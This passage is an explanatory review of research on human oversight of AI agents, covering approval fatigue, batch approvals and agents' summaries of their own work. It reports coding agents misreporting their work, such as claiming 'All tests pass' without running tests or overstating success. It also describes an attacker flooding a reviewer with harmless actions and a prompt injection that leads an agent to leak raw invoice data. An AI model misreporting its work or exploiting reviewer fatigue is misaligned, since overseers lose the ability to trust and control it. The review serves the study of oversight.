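As the AI's accuracy fell, participants' accuracy fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants disagreed with the AI 58% of the time but still gave its wrong answer the other 42%.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. This method, called cognitive forcing, appeared to give no protection against automation bias, even though it made people listen and decide before they could rely on the advice. In the last block, the participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, it would be rash to conclude that judging first does harm.

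This group's first verdicts were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the participants could still hear what they needed to hear. Their final answers were worse than their first verdicts, which means they gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first verdicts had also started to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

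After making 40 decisions about the AI's answers, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported noticing that it had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 (37.5%) when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Most participants had not learned from their decisions that the AI was failing. This is better evidence than the accuracy scores on whether approval keeps an operator informed, because it comes closer to measuring what people understood.

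People using the AI also did worse than the AI alone when it was working well. In the first block they scored 81%, while the AI was right 90% of the time. Physicians often dismiss correct advice in favour of their first impressions, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In the other three blocks, people using the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone, so the combination didn't match the better of the two in any block.

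A real malfunction might be slower or more erratic than this one, and the blocks always came in the same order. The participants had only a sound and a few facts about each patient. A doctor on a ward could examine the patient, but would also be tired and interrupted, and would have no particular reason to expect a test.

### When more requests mean less protection

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that when people overlook much of what they approve, asking them to approve more can backfire, because each unnecessary request uses up attention they will need for a dangerous one later.

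Turan compares two guards for a coding agent, where a guard is software that scores the risk of each proposed action, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a human reviewer. One guard sends five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. The second seems safer only if the reviewer reads the five-hundredth request as carefully as the fifth.

The argument rests on a simulation. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests, where C stands for capacity. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. For the nth request:

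reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. At 25 seconds a payment, the payments operator would fall to that lowest rate in about 27 minutes.

A dangerous action can get through in two ways. Either the guard gives it a low score and never asks, or the guard asks and a tired reviewer says yes. Sending more requests reduces the first kind of error and increases the second, so the safest setting lies somewhere in between. Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding actions, chosen to be hard to judge:

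| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send for approval | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25 and a cautious guard sends 88% of routine actions for approval. Fifty harmless actions then produce 44 requests, and by the time the malicious action arrives, the reviewer is missing about 40% of dangers. If the guard sends only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts missing more dangers.

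Turan is clear that these results come from a simulation. No human reviewer took part, and it is unsurprising that asking too often does harm when the simulated reviewer tires in this way. The guard was also weak, which is why so many dangerous actions get through even at the best settings. The less obvious result is that the best number of requests depends on how fast people tire, which an organisation could measure.

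Anthropic's experiment provides a rough check on Turan's simulation. Its testers did block less as the prompts added up, as Turan assumes, but they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start, while the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. If real reviewers are more like those testers, Turan's remedy of sending fewer requests would reduce fatigue but not solve the larger problem, which is that they approve about five out of six dangerous commands even before they tire.

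If a guard asks for approval only for "risky" actions, somebody's idea of risk determines which requests it drops. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label all 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

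### How developers handle permission requests

Developers' accounts are more mixed than the experimental results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some evidently read carefully at some times and skim at others.

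Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things, "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third interviewee said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

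The share of people who say they read carefully is more than three times the share of Anthropic's testers who blocked a dangerous command. These were different groups doing different tasks, and a person can read a command carefully without seeing that it is dangerous. One interviewee paid close attention to a request and approved it, but the agent then did something they had not expected.

An approval is also weak evidence of what the operator wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against tools that learn from past approvals which actions to allow in future, because a long run of approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline. Such a tool would keep allowing actions that a tired operator had approved out of habit.

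### Requests that people do read

In the same survey, 76.6% of the developers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Anthropic's figures also suggest that scrutiny varies with the request, since the users who approve 97% of single permission prompts reject 39% of the agent's plans.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence that approving each action can work. People from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every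 action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

They did this in an average total of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per decision, which is a third of the time the payments operator has. A shortage of time therefore cannot be the whole reason approvers miss things. Other conditions in Yan's study made the task easier. Eighteen requests are too few to cause much fatigue, and more than a third of the actions went too far, so participants were not looking for rare events. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount, and did not recommend approval. The participants also knew the day's tasks and could compare each request with them.

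People approved a smaller share of requests outside those tasks when more was at stake. They approved 88% of requests to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which seems harmless, but 35% of requests to read bank transactions and 21% of requests to announce publicly that the user was travelling. No real money or privacy was at risk, so people might be stricter about their own bank accounts.

Asking people to approve fewer actions made no visible difference at this scale. For another 44 participants, a model handled eight of the harmless or necessary actions, and they decided on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than participants who decided on all 18. Both workloads were probably too light for fatigue to matter.

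Making misses more consequential can also help people find rare targets. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets made people faster and more accurate at detecting the rare ones, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Workplaces often reward the opposite. Safahi recalls reviewers whose managers measured them on the number of cases they cleared. Every payment they held up brought a complaint, and nobody thanked them for correctly stopping one.

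Operators may not be able to tell how well they are doing. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly chose "ask", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group who had to approve each action, yet the two groups felt about equally in control.

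## What is lost when many recommendations are combined into one approval?

People who have to answer too many requests stop reading them, so an obvious remedy is to ask less often and let each answer cover more. Summary approval does this in three ways. In a batch, one click approves many separate cases. A digest, such as a weekly report that an AI agent answered 2,300 customers and refunded £14,000, summarises a stream of decisions, and whoever signs it off approves them all. A standing rule, such as "pay any invoice under £500 that matches an order", or a plan approved in advance covers decisions that nobody has made yet.

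| Form | What the operator sees | What the operator usually misses | Refusing one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | A list of cases, often with a total | The evidence behind each case | Possible only if the screen lets the operator remove it |
| Digest | Counts, totals and a description | The cases themselves, including unusual ones | The operator has to find the item first |
| Standing rule or plan | Conditions or intended steps | The circumstances in which they will apply | The operator has to foresee the item or catch it later |

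Real arrangements often mix these forms. The payments operator who handles 20 summaries a day approves batches by reading only digests of them. This is worse than approving plain batches, because a list of 50 payments would at least show the 50 account numbers.

People can easily underestimate what a standing rule permits, because they have to imagine the commands it will cover. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers a rule for Python practically equivalent to a rule for everything, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can, including deleting files. A developer who writes such a rule is probably thinking of the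 harmless scripts the agent has been running.

Any of the three forms can also prevent the operator from refusing a single item. Zhu and Cai argue that oversight requires meaningful alternatives, including inspecting the evidence and rejecting or modifying a plan. If a screen has one button for 50 payments, the operator can only approve all of them or none. Legislators face the same problem with an omnibus bill when they pass a bad clause because the rest of the bill has to pass.

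### Conclusions without the evidence

Organisations had this difficulty long before they had software. March and Simon (1993) call it uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient can accept or reject it but cannot check it against the evidence, and so has to decide how far to trust the sender.

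Suppose the payment software reads a scanned invoice and finds an order with an estimated 80% chance of being the right one. That is above the software's threshold, so it records a match. The batch summary counts the matches and reads "all 50 invoices match their orders". If 45 of the matches were certain and five were each 80% likely to be correct, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the five are independent. The summary gives the operator no reason to suspect a mistake.

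A summary such as "Forty-five certain matches, five probable" would be hardly any longer, and the operator would know which invoices to open. But this kind of detail tends to disappear. When people repeat a claim, they lose the information about its reliability much more than the claim itself, mainly because the reliability doesn't come to mind while they are talking.

When an AI agent reports to an operator, it is usually reporting on its own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that developers build agents to present their own processing on their own terms, and argues that having a human in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop". An operator who has only the agent's account cannot do this.

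Totals and averages hide unusual cases even when nobody has dropped a caveat. Suppose invoices average £2,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of £1,500. Totals for batches of 50 then average £100,000, with a standard deviation of about £10,600 (£1,500 × √50). If the software pays £4,000 on a £400 invoice, the batch total rises by £3,600, about a third of the ordinary variation between batches. Nobody could detect the error from the total alone, though anyone who saw the invoice beside the payment would notice that the payment was ten times too large.

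Batching also separates items that an operator would need to compare. If a supplier sends the same invoice under two numbers and the software pays both, each payment looks correct on its own. When the software randomly splits the day's 1,000 payments into 20 equal batches, the two land in the same batch only about 5% of the time (49/999), so even an operator who reads every line of a batch would usually see just one of them.

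### Ten bad payments in twenty batches

If errors are independent, 39.5% of batches, or about eight of the day's 20, contain at least one wrong payment. If the operator knew which eight, but not which payments in them were wrong, refusing them all would stop ten wrong payments and delay about 385 correct ones. Refusal therefore makes sense only if a wrong payment does more than 38 times as much harm as a delayed one. That may well be true if the money is going to a thief, but not if the amount is off by a few pounds.

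Real operators do not know which batches are affected, and refusing batches at random stops 99 good payments for every bad one. An operator who approves all 20 batches without reading them may therefore be making a reasonable choice, given the options on the screen.

Opening only a few payments in each batch misses most errors. If a batch of 50 contains one error, an operator who reads five payments has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to read 45 to have a 90% chance. Reading five from every batch means reading 100 payments a day, which takes about 42 minutes at 25 seconds each. Even if the operator recognizes every error they read, this catches an average of one bad payment in ten. On 37% of days (0.99¹⁰⁰), the sample contains no errors.

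After 20 working days, the operator would have read 2,000 payments and found about 20 errors. A sample this small is enough to estimate the error rate fairly well, but about 180 other bad payments would have gone out in the meantime.

### When errors share a cause

Software errors often share a cause, which changes the odds of catching them. Suppose the average is still ten bad payments a day, but 200 arrive together on one day in 20, when a faulty update attaches account numbers to the wrong suppliers. If the errors are spread evenly, each batch that day contains ten. Reading five payments from a single batch then finds at least one error about 69% of the time, and reading five from every batch is almost certain to find one. One discovery can also save the other 199 payments, provided the operator suspects a common cause and stops the run.

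Spot checks are therefore far better at catching a widespread fault than at catching scattered mistakes. But the operator has to keep doing them on the other 19 days. An operator who reads 100 payments a day for weeks without finding anything wrong has good reason to read fewer, and in experiments people checked least when performance was steady.

The way an organisation groups payments into batches also affects how many good payments a refusal holds up. Suppose someone alters one supplier's bank details and ten bad payments result. Random batching will scatter them, so refusing every affected batch holds up several hundred good payments. If the software groups payments by supplier, all ten land in one batch, and refusing it holds up 40 good payments.

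A shared cause of error can also make the summary misleading. If the software prepares payments from a corrupted supplier file and then checks them against the same file, the operator will read that all 50 payments match. Reading more summaries won't reveal the error, and neither will reading more items if each screen takes its data from that file. The operator needs evidence from another source, such as the account number printed on the supplier's invoice.

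### The doctors who signed denials in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a batch approval system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared incoming claims with Cigna's list of the diagnoses for which it considered each test or treatment medically necessary. Claims that did not match went to medical directors, the staff doctors who decide on denials. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

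ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, so the director could not have studied the claims individually in those two months.

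One of the denials concerned Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain whose own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed the suspicion, but Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not "medically necessary". The doctor had ordered the test because of the patient's history, which is the kind of evidence that is lost when a claim is reduced to a pair of codes in a batch.

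Individual review did not correct the denial immediately, however. On appeal, a different Cigna doctor looked at the case and upheld the denial, saying the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though van Terheyden would seem to have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

PxDx was a standing rule as well as a batch system, and Cigna exercised much of its judgement in setting the rule. In 2014, Cigna considered extending the rule to a nerve test that it had been paying for in every case without review. It estimated in an internal presentation that the change would lead it to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. If ProPublica's account is right, the signatures that followed contributed very little, and the main remaining check on a single case was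 the patient's appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

Cigna disputes this picture. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures to speed up payments to doctors. The company said the review does not deny anyone care because it comes after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. On its web page about the process, Cigna adds that 94% of the claims under this review are paid automatically and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a new diagnosis code. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

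The 94% figure is relevant to whether the system is useful, but it covers claims that no doctor needed to judge. The dispute is about the remaining claims. Cigna's most direct reply is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and maintains that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. On this account, the directors did judge each claim, using a short record that was sufficient for a simple question.

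In the lawsuit, a proposed class action filed in July 2023, patients alleged that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it complied because doctors were the ones using the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm make the decision just because "a medical director pushes the button". The court also wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even provide oversight.

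The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it had to take the patients' allegations as true. It sided with Cigna on several points. It dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment, and it found that PxDx had not been used to review the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs. The court allowed two claims to proceed, one that Cigna breached its duties as the plans' administrator and another under a California law that allows only licensed health professionals to make such denials.

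A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run from October 2026 to March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

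### What only a combined view can show

Reviewing cases one at a time can miss patterns that a summary would reveal. Van Terheyden could not have learned from a denial letter that the doctor who signed it was denying about 60,000 claims a month. The problem with denying claims in batches came to light through spreadsheets in which Cigna counted the cases each director had handled.

Bias is another pattern that single cases rarely reveal. Suppose a bank's software rejects 30% of applicants from one district and 15% of otherwise similar applicants from another. A loan officer who reads every file may find a defensible reason for each rejection, since most applications have some weakness. Somebody has to count the rejections by district to see the difference. Similarly, a person who approves 1,000 payments one at a time can miss that two are for the same invoice, though the two would be next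 to each other in a list sorted by supplier and amount.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that one supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet of agents that run continuously. Oversight then means deciding which agents deserve scrutiny and setting explicit criteria for when an agent should pause and ask a person. Whoever chooses which agents to scrutinize needs an overview of the fleet, which is some kind of digest.

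These are good arguments for combining information but weaker ones for combining approvals. An operator can study totals by supplier and still release payments separately, or remove doubtful items from a batch before approving it. A digest adds to what the operator knows if it leads them to the cases worth opening, but it can leave them knowing less if they sign it instead of opening any cases.

### Rejected plans and rejected permission requests

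Combining approvals might still be worthwhile if people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic sees a sign of this in Claude Code, where users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single permission requests. That is plausible, because a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, when asking for a different one takes little effort.

But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of steps, whether they appear in a plan or in separate requests, and rejects any plan that contains an objectionable step. If the objections are independent, the user will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of 16-step plans. Users could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures without examining plans any more carefully than single requests. Actual plans vary in length and their steps are related, so this calculation does not explain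 the difference, but it shows how much of it could come from the number of steps alone.

The two kinds of rejection may also mean different things. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, or because they forgot to mention something in their instructions. Rejecting a permission request usually means stopping a particular command. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, in which case a careful user would reject more of them. Anthropic gives no sample size or method for the comparison, and doesn't break down the reasons for rejection.

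A high rejection rate for plans does not show that people catch the dangerous parts. A user could carefully read a plan that includes the step "remove old files", reject it over its choice of database, and approve the next version with that step unchanged. The names of the files would appear only in the later permission request, which may be skipped because the user has already approved the plan.

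A fair test would show some users a dangerous step within a plan and others the same step as a single request, then compare how many people in each group stopped it. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic planted the dangerous command only in a permission prompt, so the results don't measure how many people would have stopped it in a plan.

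## How much can an operator learn from an AI agent's summary of its work?

After approving an agent's plan, a developer still has to find out whether the agent carried it out. The trace, or record of the agent's steps, may contain dozens of commands and edits, so many developers read only the short message the agent writes when it stops. Developers who accept the work based on that message are relying on the agent's own summary of what it did.

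### How much of the work a summary mentions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of an agent's work gets into its final report. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, its final report and the log of its actions. The software around the agent records the log automatically, so the agent cannot choose its wording.

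Omission is the share of logged actions to which no claim in the report refers:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

On average, reports left out 90.6% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. About a third of all claims were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, and most of the rest were about actions.

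Recoverability is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A language model, rather than a person, read each report and listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then scored the list against the log. A perfect list would score 1, and wrong or missing items lower the score. The average was 0.20.

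Both figures sound worse than they are, because they mostly reflect how short the summaries are. Each claim could match only one action, so "updated all twelve files" would count as covering a single edit. Four claims can therefore cover at most four of 59 actions, or 7%, even if they describe the session perfectly. Recoverability is limited in the same way. A list of four correct actions out of 59 scores only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, which is close to the median report's score of 0.14.

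A short summary may still be enough, since much of what an agent does doesn't matter to the operator. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 1,177 steps that web agents took in 96 tasks and judged that only 25% helped to trace or verify the answer. The rest included home page loads, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

It is more useful to ask whether a reader of the report can answer questions about the work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, had a model draw 4,799 questions from the records of 37 coding tasks, covering matters such as failures, progress, risks and decisions. A model then answered the same questions from different material:

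| What the reader had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything that had appeared in the terminal window | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when Xu and colleagues asked them the questions directly, so the missing information was available to anyone who knew to ask for it. But one agent, while repairing the web framework Django, discovered that some users who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. Its reports did not convey this, and a supervisor who had read them would have had no reason to ask about it.

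Reports often mentioned a fact without explaining it. Two human annotators examined a sample of the information that readers had failed to recover. One classified 55% of it as mentioned but unexplained, and the other 59%. Adding the evidence behind a fact raised readers' scores by 19 points, while adding another bare mention did not help. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because Xu and colleagues could see the answers when they chose the evidence. In a fairer test, rewriting whole reports at about the same length, with access to the full record, raised scores by about eight points. Agents could therefore tell operators more without writing more, although much of the gap would remain.

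The questioners and readers were again models, and a model that draws questions from a log may favour details that no supervisor needs. Xu and colleagues checked for this by having two models pick out the questions relevant to a supervisor's decisions. On the questions both models picked, readers of the reports still scored 36 points lower than readers of the full record.

### When the agent abandons its plan

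Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They calculated the share of the report's sequence that appears in the plan in the same order, and subtracted the share that appears in the log. Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests, but after editing the file it only reads other files. If its report mentions an edit and a test run, all of the report matches the plan and half matches the log, so the score is +0.5.

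The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports tracked the log when agents followed their plans, but tended to shift back toward the plan when agents abandoned it.

Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the score cannot be above zero. A departure from the plan makes a positive score possible but doesn't guarantee one, so the drift is probably real even if the correlation exaggerates it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not treat the drift as evidence of intent. A model may just use the plan as an outline when it writes the report.

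### Claims that the record does not support

A report can also be wrong about what it does mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often this happens by having a model decide whether the log supported each claim, but the method failed its validation. On a sample of 99 claims, the model found support for 67% and a person found support for 36%. Their agreement was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers published the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. One claim they checked by hand was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched the text of the test files but never run a test.

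Human annotation gives a better estimate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared each report with the record, and another verified the result. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 162 reports (37%).

Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had tested the previous version. The tests and the health check were real, which makes such claims hard to doubt. Overstated success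 may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenges, because users discover unfinished work when they try to use it, while a wrong explanation of why something works can go unnoticed for a long time.

Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more dependable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports with unsupported claims, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator with little time should spend it checking claims of success.

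Training may explain the difference. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, suggests that developers of AI models may reward correct code and finished tasks more than honest reporting because honesty is harder to measure. If so, agents could become better programmers without becoming better at reporting on their work.

### How many errors readers catch

Operators could make up for a poor summary by checking the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser, in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026).

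In the opening study, participants worked with the agent's ordinary trace, a long list of steps with summaries in between. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent added only two items to a food order, but a participant read in the trace that it had added three and believed it.

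Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of condensing the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account that cited screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough, but participants' explanations support it. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement, but sensible steps can still include a misread price.

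For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the trace and the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
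| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the redesigned one.

The redesign made people more confident in their mistakes, but this result is based on 11 judgements per display, and its statistical interval only just excludes zero. The interval for the time saved includes zero. The checklist may have contributed to the misplaced confidence, because the researchers prepared it by hand and deliberately kept the agent's errors in it. When the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick.

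Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their system shows live copies of the web pages the agent relied on, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. Fourteen people used it for half their tasks and a standard list of source links for the other half. They could read the full trace in both cases. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the live pages and 168 with the links. Their confidence across all tasks was 6.05 out of 7 with the live pages and 4.82 with the links. Accuracy was 82.1% with the live pages and 75.0% with the links, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants found the right one in 19 of 28 attempts with the live pages and 17 of 28 with the links.

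The time saved helps anyone with a long queue of work to check. But in both studies confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy, and an operator who feels more confident without catching more errors may check less next time.

### The shortcuts developers take

Checking was the only task participants had in these studies. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, about how they oversee agents at work. Most rarely watched an agent while it ran, and they relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the result.

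One shortcut was to treat the plan as proof of what the agent had done. One developer said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what happened in between. Yet Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. If reports also tend to match the plan when the agent has abandoned it, a developer who compares the two may find that they agree even though the agent did something else.

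Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests is quicker than reading the code and often sensible, but several participants pointed out that it depends on the quality of the tests. It also depends on the agent having run them. Even good tests could not have revealed that the agent with 225 passing tests had sent its work to the wrong place.

Another habit was to skim the agent's outputs, explanations and change summaries for anything odd. Skimming would miss most overstated claims of success, which rarely look odd, and any problems the agent left out.

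Finally, developers trusted the agent most in areas they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they produced similar answers. Similar answers justify more confidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two models with similar training may well make some of the same ones.

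Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, not as laziness. Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, which limits what a shortcut can miss. Some participants were stricter, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would later rely on an exact account of the code. The study draws on 17 interviews from the summer of 2025, so it shows that developers use these shortcuts but not how common they are or how many errors they let through.

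### A permitted action with a forbidden result

Even an accurate description of an action can leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

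The request looks harmless because the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. To tell that the action is forbidden, the user has to know what went into the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which an action permitted on its own completes a workflow the user has forbidden. Approving each action separately offers little protection against this if each prompt describes only the next step.

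Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Separate monitoring software records what the agent does without relying on the agent's description. Whenever the agent builds a file from other files, the software records those files as its sources, along with those files' own sources, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoice rows whatever the agent calls it. Before the agent sends the file, the screen shows the user's original restriction verbatim, the exact file and recipient, and a statement of the combined effect: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user can open the recorded events behind that statement.

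Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, of which six broke the user's restrictions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
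| The same, with the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the full log, organised by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the short description, and adding information without reorganising it accounted for 22.5 of those points. It also accounted for 19.6 of the 24.6 points gained in comprehension.

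The effect of better organisation is uncertain. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the full log. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organisation may have helped a great deal or not at all. The interval for its effect on comprehension also includes zero. The evidence that it saved time is slightly stronger, with an interval of 0.1 to 11 seconds saved.

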